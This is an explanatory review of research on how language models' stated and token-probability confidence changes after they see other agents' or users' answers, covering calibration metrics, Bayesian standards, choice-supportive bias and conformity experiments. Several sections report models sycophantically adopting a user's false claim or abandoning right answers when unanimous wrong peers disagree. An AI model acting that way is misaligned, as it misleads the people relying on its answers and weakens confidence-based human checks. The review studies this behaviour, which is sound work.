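# How Language Models' Stated Confidence Changes After They See Other Agents' Views

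## What a model's confidence is and how a shift in it is judged

Large language models can report how sure they are of an answer, usually as a percentage. Developers who run several models on the same problem use these numbers to choose between conflicting answers, to weight votes, or to decide when a person should check the result. In these systems, a model usually reads what other agents have written, and its confidence often changes as a result. Researchers measure how far the confidence moves and whether it still predicts correctness afterwards.

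In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. One question was whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 degrees (option A) or 25.3 degrees (option B). Suppose a model picks B with 80% confidence, then learns that a peer, meaning another agent whose answer it can see, picked A and gets 70% of such questions right. Under assumptions set out below, the model's confidence in B should fall to 63%. Staying at 80% would ignore the peer, and dropping to 20% would treat the peer as far more reliable than it is.

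### Five ways to read confidence

*Stated confidence* is the certainty a model reports when asked; many papers call it verbalized confidence. Measuring it requires only the model's text output, so researchers can do so with any commercial system. Some researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100, others for a word such as "low" or "highest" that they map to a number. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) also asked how many times out of ten the model would call a statement true.

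*Token probability* comes from the model's output distribution instead. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it computes a score for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the scores of the option letters and convert them into probabilities:

confidence in option i = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)

Here xᵢ is the score of option i, and τ is a "temperature" that flattens the distribution as it grows. If B leads A by 4.6 points, confidence in B is 0.99 at τ = 1 but 0.80 at τ = 3.3. Kumaran and colleagues fitted τ = 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, by minimising its calibration error on a separate run of questions. So even a probability read directly from the model usually needs correcting before it matches how often the model is right.

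For free-text answers, which have no option letters, *sequence likelihood* averages over the whole answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) exponentiates the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, which gives the geometric mean of their probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 yield 0.6. The weakness is that wording affects the score. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" make the same claim, but their tokens have different probabilities.

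*P(True)* avoids the wording problem by asking the model about the claim. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability the model gave to (A). However, a model's confidence can depend on who appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

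The last signal is a *probe on hidden states*, the internal activations a model computes while producing its output. A researcher collects the activations for answers already marked right or wrong and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. Tran trains the probe on first answers and then freezes it, so that readings before and after a follow-up message are comparable. The probe learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training set, which may not be truth itself. It also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. Tran found that these signals can disagree about the same answer once a user has replied, so a researcher who reports that confidence fell has to say which signal fell.

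### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is *calibrated* if answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far scores are from calibrated. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The *Brier score*, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. *AUROC* depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

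A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states 70% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Its Brier score is 0.21. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that always states its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers tell which answers to trust.

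A second model also gets seven right, but states 90% confidence on those seven and 60% on the three it misses. Its ECE is 0.25, which is much worse. But its AUROC is 1 and its Brier score is 0.115, because it ranks every right answer above every wrong one and only the confidence levels are off. The second model is far more useful for a system that must decide which answers to accept. A developer can rescale its confidence levels, but rescaling a constant confidence wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

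ECE values from different papers are not strictly comparable, because ECE depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. For example, Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while other researchers use bins of equal width.

### How well calibrated models are when they answer alone

Early work tested whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, using its average accuracy on each type of problem as the target. Its stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of arithmetic, although the raw token probability did better on multiplication and division. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that the token probabilities of models with up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated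 on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that larger models were better calibrated. Further training on human feedback appeared to ruin this calibration, but a single temperature adjustment largely restored it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probability for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE).

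More recent models are still overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, found a mean stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. In one test, the model guesses a person's age at death from sex and current age, then states the probability that the guess falls within a given number of years. The true probability comes from US life tables. Stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the true probability did. With a margin of one year, models stated 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

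On the same test, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The chat models' stated confidence was a multiple of 5% in 91% of reports, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. This rounding may hide a small change in confidence, because a model that reports only multiples of 5% cannot give a figure like the 63% in the opening example.

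A second benchmark, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), shows a wide spread among commercial models. It tested fifteen models on 200 private four-option questions, a quarter of them unknowable by design. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The paper also stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on a difference between the top two models that disappears when rounded to three decimals.

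Some models' stated confidence is barely better than chance at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, even before they see another agent's view. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested GPT-4o and three open models without extended reasoning. Token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical stated confidence. This is consistent with the results of Tian and colleagues, who compared calibration rather than how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

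### What a peer's disagreement should do to the number

A drop in confidence under disagreement is not always a weakness. Disagreement from a peer who is usually right is evidence, and a model would be wrong to ignore it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer, or accept an unsupported assertion that happens to be true.

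Their experiments show why the distinction matters in practice. They gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models exam-style questions, each with a claim supporting one of the options. The models followed a source more often when its stated track record was better, as they should. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. For half the questions in this comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so a low rate of change can mean that a model is stubborn rather than robust. The experiments measured changed answers, not confidence scores, but any measured drop in confidence is ambiguous in the same way.

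Bayes' rule gives a standard for how large the drop should be. For a question with two options:

P(B is right | peer says A) = P(peer says A | B is right) × P(B is right) / P(peer says A)

In the opening example, the model starts with 0.80 confidence in B, and a peer with 70% accuracy says A. The probability that B is right and the peer says A is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. The probability that A is right and the peer says A is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The total probability that the peer says A is therefore 0.38. The model's confidence in B should fall by 17 points, to 0.24/0.38 = 0.63, and the model should keep B as its answer.

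The table repeats the calculation for other peers, always starting from 0.80 in B.

| Peer's accuracy | Confidence in B after the peer says A | Confidence in B after the peer says B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The model should switch only if the peer's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. Disagreement moves the model's confidence further than agreement does, because there is less room above 0.80 than below it. For the peer with 70% accuracy, disagreement moves it 17 points and agreement moves it 10. A stronger reaction to opposition than to support is therefore evidence of a bias only if the difference exceeds the one in the table.

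This benchmark depends on conditions that many real exchanges don't meet. One is that the model's starting confidence must be calibrated. A model with the average overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured might state 88% when 79% would be accurate. If the same peer then disagrees, Bayes' rule gives 76% from the stated figure and 62% from the accurate one.

Judging a shift also requires knowing how accurate the peer is. Kumaran and colleagues state this accuracy in the prompt. Atwell and colleagues instead ask the model for its prior and for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They then compare its updated confidence with the result of applying Bayes' rule to those estimates. Their method doesn't require an answer key, but it tests only whether the update is consistent with the model's own estimates, which may be wrong.

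The number of options also matters. With four options, a wrong peer could have chosen any of three, so its choice of A is stronger evidence for A than it would be with fewer options. If the model starts with 0.80 on B and the rest split evenly among the other three options, and the peer's errors are also evenly spread, B falls to 0.57 and A rises from 0.07 to 0.33.

Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. If two peers who are each right 70% of the time both say A, confidence in B should fall to 0.42 if they reached that answer separately, but stay at 0.63, the level after the first peer's answer, if the second copied the first. Lin and colleagues warn in their survey that agents built on the same base model may reproduce the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence. A response that only repeats one's own view is even weaker evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of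 Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a person who proposes a hypothesis to a chatbot and receives data generated as if that hypothesis were true. A person who treats the data as independent evidence is, on average, no more likely to choose the true hypothesis than before.

### Initial-answer and current-answer confidence

Once a model can change its answer, "its confidence" can mean two things. *Initial-answer confidence* is confidence in the option the model chose first, measured again after exposure even if the model has switched to another. *Current-answer confidence* is confidence in whichever option the model holds now. Kumaran and colleagues draw this distinction and base their main analyses on initial-answer confidence.

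Suppose the model in the opening example gives in completely and now answers A with 90% confidence. This one change lowers its initial-answer confidence from 80% to 10% and raises its current-answer confidence from 80% to 90%.

Averages can mislead in the same way. For example, a model might answer ten two-option questions with 80% confidence each. After a peer disagrees, it keeps five answers at 60% confidence and switches the other five, with 90% confidence in the new answers. Mean current-answer confidence falls only from 80% to 75%, which suggests that the peer had little effect, but mean initial-answer confidence falls from 80% to 35%.

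Comparing a model's shift in confidence with Bayes' rule requires its confidence in its initial answer, because the rule describes belief in a fixed claim. A system that chooses among agents has only their current answers, so it needs confidence in those answers to be well calibrated. An experimenter can compute either measure from the other when there are only two options, but not when there are four. For example, a model that switched from B to A and now gives A 60% could give B anything from 0% to 40%, so the experimenter must ask about B separately or read its token probability.

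## One piece of advice from another model

In the simplest case of influence, a model learns one peer's answer and how often that peer is right. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London studied this case in *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They found two opposite errors. Models grew more confident in an answer when they could see that they had already given it, and they lost too much confidence in it when another model disagreed.

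### The two-turn experiment

In the first turn, the model chooses between two latitudes for a city, as in the Ban Pa Sak question. The researchers set the wrong latitude 50% higher or lower than the right one, so that Gemma 3 12B would answer about 75% of the questions correctly.

In the second turn, the model reads about another language model, supposedly trained on the same dataset, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invent this adviser and make it agree with the model's first answer, oppose it, or give a blank answer ("xx"). They also leave the model's own first answer in the conversation or replace it with "xx". With six accuracy levels, this makes 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered the same 2,000 questions in each.

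A language model has only the text of the conversation to go on, so the researchers can record its choice and its confidence, delete the choice, and ask again. This hidden-answer condition lets them separate the effect of seeing an earlier answer from the effect of the advice. They could not run it on people, who remember what they have just said.

Confidence in this experiment is the token probability described earlier, rescaled with a temperature of 3.3, not a number the model states. On 40,000 separate questions, it had an expected calibration error of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88, so it was a reasonable starting point for comparing the model with Bayes' rule. The main analyses track confidence in the model's initial answer.

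### Choice-supportive bias

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see its first answer, and in 13.1% when it could. With the first answer visible, the model never changed its answer after supporting or blank advice. Opposing advice reversed 85.0% of the hidden answers and 39.2% of the visible ones.

The blank advice gives the cleanest test because it contains no new information. Average confidence in the first answer rose by 0.21 when that answer was visible, but did not change when it was hidden. The starting confidence already reflects whatever led the model to its choice, so seeing the choice again should not raise it. Kumaran and colleagues call this increase a *choice-supportive bias*, after the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

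A model might also stick to a visible answer simply by copying it. To test this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a task the model always gets right, and replaced its visible first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own. Copying alone can't explain the bias, although the model kept about a quarter of the planted answers.

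Another possibility is that text in the prompt influences the model more than knowledge stored in its weights. The researchers listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the first answer and the facts needed to check it were both in the text. The gap remained, with the model changing 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma 3 12B then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, not a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model favours an answer because it appears to be its own. However, the prompt also listed the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made that model's answer less persuasive.

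Two other papers report similar results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own, and suggest that a model treats having written an answer as a sign that it was sure of it. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that removing labels showing who wrote each response in a debate made models less likely to stick to their own answers, and also less likely to defer to their peers.

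### Overweighting of opposing advice

When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, it changed its confidence far too much in response to opposing advice. For each question, Kumaran and colleagues divided the observed change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. The average ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.1 for supporting advice.

In the opening example, the model has 0.80 confidence in B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should drop by 0.17, to 0.63. A drop 2.58 times as large is about 0.43, which lowers confidence in B to 0.37. The model then switches to A, although B is still the better choice. If the adviser agrees instead, confidence rises to 0.90 under Bayes' rule and to 0.91 under the observed ratio for agreement.

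These figures are illustrative, because each ratio is an average over many starting confidences and levels of accuracy, and no single ratio could hold for all of them. For example, an adviser with 90% accuracy should lower a confidence of 0.80 by 0.49. Even a fall to zero would be only 1.6 times that, so higher ratios at this starting confidence can come only from less accurate advisers.

Part of the gap between 2.58 and 1.1 also comes from the probability scale, which leaves little room above 0.80. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)), don't have this problem. On a two-option question, Bayes' rule adds a fixed amount of log-odds when a given adviser agrees and subtracts the same amount when the adviser disagrees, whatever the starting confidence. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, the amount is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The fall from 0.80 to 0.37 is a change of 1.94 in log-odds. If agreement also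 moved the model by 1.94, its confidence would rise to 0.97, which is 1.6 times the Bayesian rise. A model that overweighted all advice equally would therefore still show unequal ratios. But the observed ratio for supporting advice is 1.1, well below 1.6, so in this example the model gives opposing advice extra weight.

The model's starting confidence strongly predicted whether it would switch answers. The relationship was roughly linear across all conditions combined, but it was close to a threshold when the first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it. In that case, the model nearly always switched below a certain confidence and mostly kept its answer above it. The table compares the confidence at which the model switched half the time with the confidence at which it should switch under Bayes' rule.

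| Adviser's accuracy | Bayes' rule says to switch below | Gemma 3 12B switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The prompt states that 50% accuracy is chance, so an adviser with that accuracy is guessing. Disagreement from such an adviser still overturned half of the answers held with 0.77 confidence.

Some of the steepness probably comes from how the model picks its answer. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1 but computed confidence at 3.3, so a modest change in confidence can greatly change how often the model picks an option. A model with a rescaled confidence of 0.60 in an option picks it 79% of the time, and at 0.70 it picks it 94% of the time.

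The link between confidence and switching is a correlation, but a follow-up provides causal evidence that confidence affects a related decision, whether to answer a question at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let Gemma 3 27B decline to answer. They computed the difference between its internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked. The model declined less often when pushed towards high confidence and more often when pushed towards low confidence.

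### How one model can be both stubborn and easily shaken

Both biases affect the model's final confidence in its initial answer, and which one dominates depends on what the model can see. The next table gives the average gap between that confidence and the Bayesian value for the three models whose token scores allowed the comparison. Positive values mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
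|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Blank | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Supporting | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Supporting | Visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposing | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 12B overweights opposing advice whether its first answer is hidden or visible, but it ends up severely underconfident when the answer is hidden and only slightly overconfident when it is visible. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that, after subtracting the boost from seeing the first answer, opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have. In the opening example, the advice lowers confidence by 0.34, and seeing the first answer raises it by about 0.21. The model ends at 0.67, close to the Bayesian 0.63, because the excess drop and the boost nearly cancel. An experimenter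 who tested the model only with its first answer visible might conclude that it handles advice well.

The errors don't always cancel, as GPT-4o's results show. With blank advice, it changed only 0.7% of its answers when they were visible, compared with 35.2% when they were hidden. But opposing advice reversed 83.8% of its visible answers, almost as many as the 87.9% of hidden ones. Its confidence also fell by 0.15 when the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, so about half of its underconfidence with hidden answers and opposing advice may come from the second prompt itself rather than the disagreement.

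The ratios for opposing advice were similar or higher in these models, at 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. For supporting advice, the ratios were 1.26 and 1.08. GPT-4o answered a harder version of the latitude questions because it had got 93% of the original ones right.

The researchers had no access to token scores for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, so they could measure only how often it changed its answer. It did so 42.6% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible, so extended reasoning didn't remove the choice-supportive bias. This test used 150 questions per condition, compared with 500 for GPT-4o.

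DeepSeek 7B, a small chat model, behaved differently. It scored near chance on the latitude questions, so the researchers instead asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8. It changed its answer more often after agreement (47.2%) than after opposition (33.7%), and the adviser's accuracy made no significant difference. The model can't be described as overweighting advice, because it couldn't use advice at all.

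For Gemma 3 12B, the pattern did extend beyond questions about latitudes. The researchers fitted a regression on four-option factual questions, with three predictors: the model's starting confidence, the advice, and whether the model could see its first answer. The same regression also closely fitted the model's confidence and switching on multiple-choice maths problems.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to defer to others. They argue that sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because the models barely overweighted supporting advice and resisted advice more when their own answer was visible. The first point is weak, since sycophancy would do little to move a model when the speaker already agrees with it, but the second is harder to explain as deference. Shapira and colleagues give another reason to doubt that models change their answers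 mainly to please someone. They told four frontier models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim moved the models by a similar amount in both cases.

### Too much weight on the advice or too little on the prior

A model can overreact to a peer by giving the peer's answer too much weight or its own starting view too little. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) separates these two errors by treating the final log-odds of an answer as the starting log-odds multiplied by a weight, plus a term for the new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, this weight is 1. Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models on arithmetic problems.

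A low weight on the model's starting log-odds can reverse its answer even when it judges the adviser correctly. In the opening example, the starting log-odds of B are 1.39. Multiplying them by a weight of 0.4 and subtracting the correct 0.85 for the adviser's disagreement gives −0.29, or a confidence of 0.43 in B, so the model switches to A.

But discounting the prior can't by itself explain Gemma 3 12B's behaviour. With the same weight on the prior, agreement from the adviser would leave confidence at 0.80, whereas the observed ratio implies a rise to 0.91. In this example, the model would reproduce both average ratios if it gave the prior a weight of about 0.65 and counted the advice 1.7 times as heavily as it should.

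Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found little discounting. They added a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to exam questions and sampled up to 500 answers per question from three small reasoning models. For answers that started with a probability between 10% and 90%, a hint shifted the log-odds by roughly the same amount wherever they started, which corresponds to a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 on the starting log-odds.

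The two papers use different methods as well as different tasks. Kawada and Kellis read the probability of each answer directly from the model, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after the model had reasoned at length. Reasoning may restore some of the weight the model gives its prior, but neither paper tests that directly.

### Whether models use the adviser's stated accuracy

Gemma 3 12B took the adviser's accuracy into account, since a more accurate adviser could overturn more confident answers. Later experiments found that other small models responded much less to accuracy. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B hints from a source with a stated accuracy between 0% and 100%. Under Bayes' rule, a hint on a four-option question should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by ln(3r/(1 − r)), where r is the source's accuracy. The change is zero at 25%, the accuracy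 of random guessing, and negative below that.

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the shift by 5.89, enough to take a probability from 5% to 95%. The shift increased by 1.46 in Qwen, enough to go from 33% to 67%, and by 0.40 in Gemma, enough to go from 45% to 55%. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when told that the source was never right. They did move away from an option when told outright in a hint that it was wrong, so they could use negative evidence but failed to infer it from the accuracy figure.

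A test of when models ask for help gives a similar result. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let seven open models either answer a question themselves or use an expert's answer. When consulting the expert carried no score penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate at which models asked by −4.3 to +5.6 percentage points. Given the models' measured confidence, the rate should have risen by 42 to 72 points. Six of the seven models identified the stated accuracy correctly every time, so the difficulty was in using the figure rather than reading it. The experiment measured whether models seek advice, which may differ from how they treat advice they have already received.

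Newer and larger models at least respond in the right direction to a source's stated accuracy. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a wrong suggestion more often as that accuracy rose, even when they had already answered correctly. The researchers recorded answers but not confidence, so their results can't show whether these models still change their confidence more than Bayes' rule allows.

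### What an invented adviser can and cannot test

The adviser in the latitude experiment gives whatever answer the condition requires, so in the opposing condition it contradicts the model on every question. If the model is right 75% of the time, the adviser is right only 25% of the time, whatever accuracy the prompt states. The comparison with Bayes' rule therefore tests whether the model adjusts its confidence correctly given what the prompt says, but it can't show whether confidence still predicts correctness after real advice.

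The prompt also says that the adviser was trained on the same dataset, so the two models may make the same mistakes. The Bayesian calculation by Kumaran and colleagues assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model with 80% accuracy and an adviser with 70% accuracy are both right on 62% of questions, compared with 56% if their errors were independent. The model's confidence should then fall from 0.80 to 0.69 when they disagree and rise to 0.84 when they agree, rather than to 0.63 and 0.90. By that standard, the overreaction to opposition would be even larger, and the response to support would no longer look nearly correct.

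The results may also not apply to the percentages that models state. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probability did not consistently predict one better than the other. When a peer disagrees, stated confidence could therefore fall further than token probability, or barely change while token probability drops sharply.

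## Six peers who all give the same answer

In multi-agent systems, a model often reads a whole group's answers at once, and the group may agree. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how six simulated peers affect a model's answer and stated confidence. The peers give no reasons or accuracy figures, so the model has little information beyond how many of them chose each option.

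### The two-round experiment

In the first round, the model answers a multiple-choice question and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The prompt defines 1 as guessing at random, 5 as probably right but easily wrong, and 10 as virtually certain. In the second round, the model reads six lines such as "Mary: I go with (B)", then answers and rates its confidence again. Its first answer stays visible in the conversation.

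The researchers wrote the peers' lines to fit one of three conditions. Unanimous right peers all give the correct answer, and unanimous wrong peers all give the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Among mixed peers, the baseline, three give the correct answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. Half of the prompts also gave one peer a title such as "team leader", which had a smaller effect than agreement. The figures below exclude prompts with titles unless stated otherwise.

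Four small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) answered 2,500 questions from seven datasets. Four of the datasets were reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, on geometric shapes, logical deduction, sequences of events and shuffled objects. The other three were MMLU-Pro (exam questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

### Harmful and beneficial revision

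The models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones when peers gave mixed answers, and 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with mixed peers and 51.5% when all six peers were right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Errors also converged when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, because the models switched 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to that one.

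The four models differed enormously:

| Model | Harmful, mixed peers | Harmful, unanimous wrong | Beneficial, mixed peers | Beneficial, unanimous right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |

Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma rarely did. Mistral is an exception to the main result. Its harmful revisions rose by 10 points when the peers were unanimously wrong, but its beneficial revisions rose by 16 points when they were unanimously right.

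Qu and colleagues point out that the two rates come from different questions. The questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, which may limit how much its peers can help.

The choice of baseline also contributes to the asymmetry. With mixed peers on a four-option question, three choose the right answer and one chooses each wrong answer, so the right answer leads each wrong one by two votes. If all six peers choose the same wrong answer, the right answer trails it by six, a swing of eight votes. If all six choose the right answer, its lead grows from two to six, a swing of four. If every vote moved the log-odds equally, unanimous wrong peers would therefore have twice the effect of unanimous right ones. The researchers' regression gives odds ratios of 28.5 for harm and 5.2 for benefit. Their logarithms are 3.35 and 1.65, a ratio of almost exactly two to one, although the raw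 percentages give a ratio closer to three.

Comparing the two unanimous conditions directly avoids this problem, because all six peers oppose the model's first answer in both. The rates are 62.9% and 51.5%, a much smaller gap.

Larger models showed the opposite pattern, as right peers swayed them more often than wrong peers did. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) showed 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters the answers of four unanimous peers. On the exam benchmark MMLU, wrong peers overturned 22.8% of right answers, while right peers corrected 59.1% of wrong ones. The rates were 54.8% and 70.0% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% and 95.1% on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. The prompt didn't show the model its own first answer, which may explain part of the difference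 from the smaller models. Conformity to wrong peers on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across the models. More accurate models conformed less, but conformity was unrelated to size.

Giving in to six peers can also be rational. Suppose a model has 0.80 confidence in B on a four-option question, with the rest split evenly, and all six peers say A. If each peer is right only 40% of the time, but they answer independently and spread their errors evenly, Bayes' rule raises A from 0.07 to 0.82. If five of them copied the first, B should stay ahead at 0.75. The prompt doesn't include the peers' accuracy or independence, so a model that switches to a wrong answer may still have reasoned well. The switch may not even depend on the answer coming from peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examines whether a stated answer can have this effect without a speaker.

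Frontier models also follow unanimous groups, but mainly when the group's answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times. It then chose between its most common answer and an alternative, while up to ten invented participants all backed whichever of the two it chose less often without them.

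With ten participants, the share of answers matching the group rose by 49 percentage points when the alternative was a word the model had often used. It rose by 30 points when the alternative was a word close in meaning that the model had never used, and didn't rise when the word was far in meaning. The experiment didn't measure stated confidence. Several words can fit such a blank, so a shift towards the group isn't necessarily an error.

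### Stated confidence after following the group

In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models' stated confidence fell on average when they followed a unanimous group. After harmful revisions, it was on average 0.46 points lower than in the first round when the peers were unanimously wrong, and 0.39 lower when they were mixed. After beneficial revisions, it was 0.45 lower when the peers were unanimously right and 0.22 lower when they were mixed. These figures are for confidence in the current answer, so they don't show how far confidence in the abandoned answer fell.

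Only some models show the small extra drop in confidence under unanimous peers. After harmful revisions, Llama's rating rose by 0.03 with unanimous wrong peers but fell by 0.40 with mixed peers. For beneficial revisions, the extra drop comes entirely from Mistral, whose rating fell by 1.47 with unanimous right peers and rose by 0.28 with mixed ones. The other three models lost less confidence with unanimous peers than with mixed ones. The evidence is stronger that unanimous groups changed many answers but barely changed the ratings.

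After harmful revisions, the confidence rating fell slightly further on average when the peers were unanimously wrong than when they were mixed. If the peers are better than chance, the rating should be higher in the unanimous case, because all six peers support the model's new answer, whereas at most one does in the mixed case. The two sets of revisions contain different questions, which may account for some of this discrepancy.

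The largest drop came when none of the peers gave an answer. In a separate test, the researchers varied how many of the six peers gave an answer, with those peers split evenly between right and wrong answers. The rest said something like "I am not sure about this one."

| Peers who gave an answer | Answers changed | Mean change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | −2.93 |
| 2 | 31.2% | −0.90 |
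| 4 | 31.5% | −0.54 |
| 6 | 34.9% | −0.33 |

The models' confidence fell most when they changed the fewest answers. The uncertainty of six peers might be a sign that a question is hard, but it gives no reason to prefer one option over another. The confidence ratings may just reflect the doubtful tone of the conversation, although the experiment can't confirm this.

This is a problem for any system that treats a drop in confidence as a warning. Suppose a system asks a person to check an answer whenever the confidence rating falls by two points. Judging by the averages, it would flag answers when all the peers are unsure, although three quarters of those answers stay the same, but not when unanimous wrong peers overturn most of the right answers. A lower threshold wouldn't separate harmful revisions from beneficial ones, because the average drop was almost the same after both (0.46 and 0.45).

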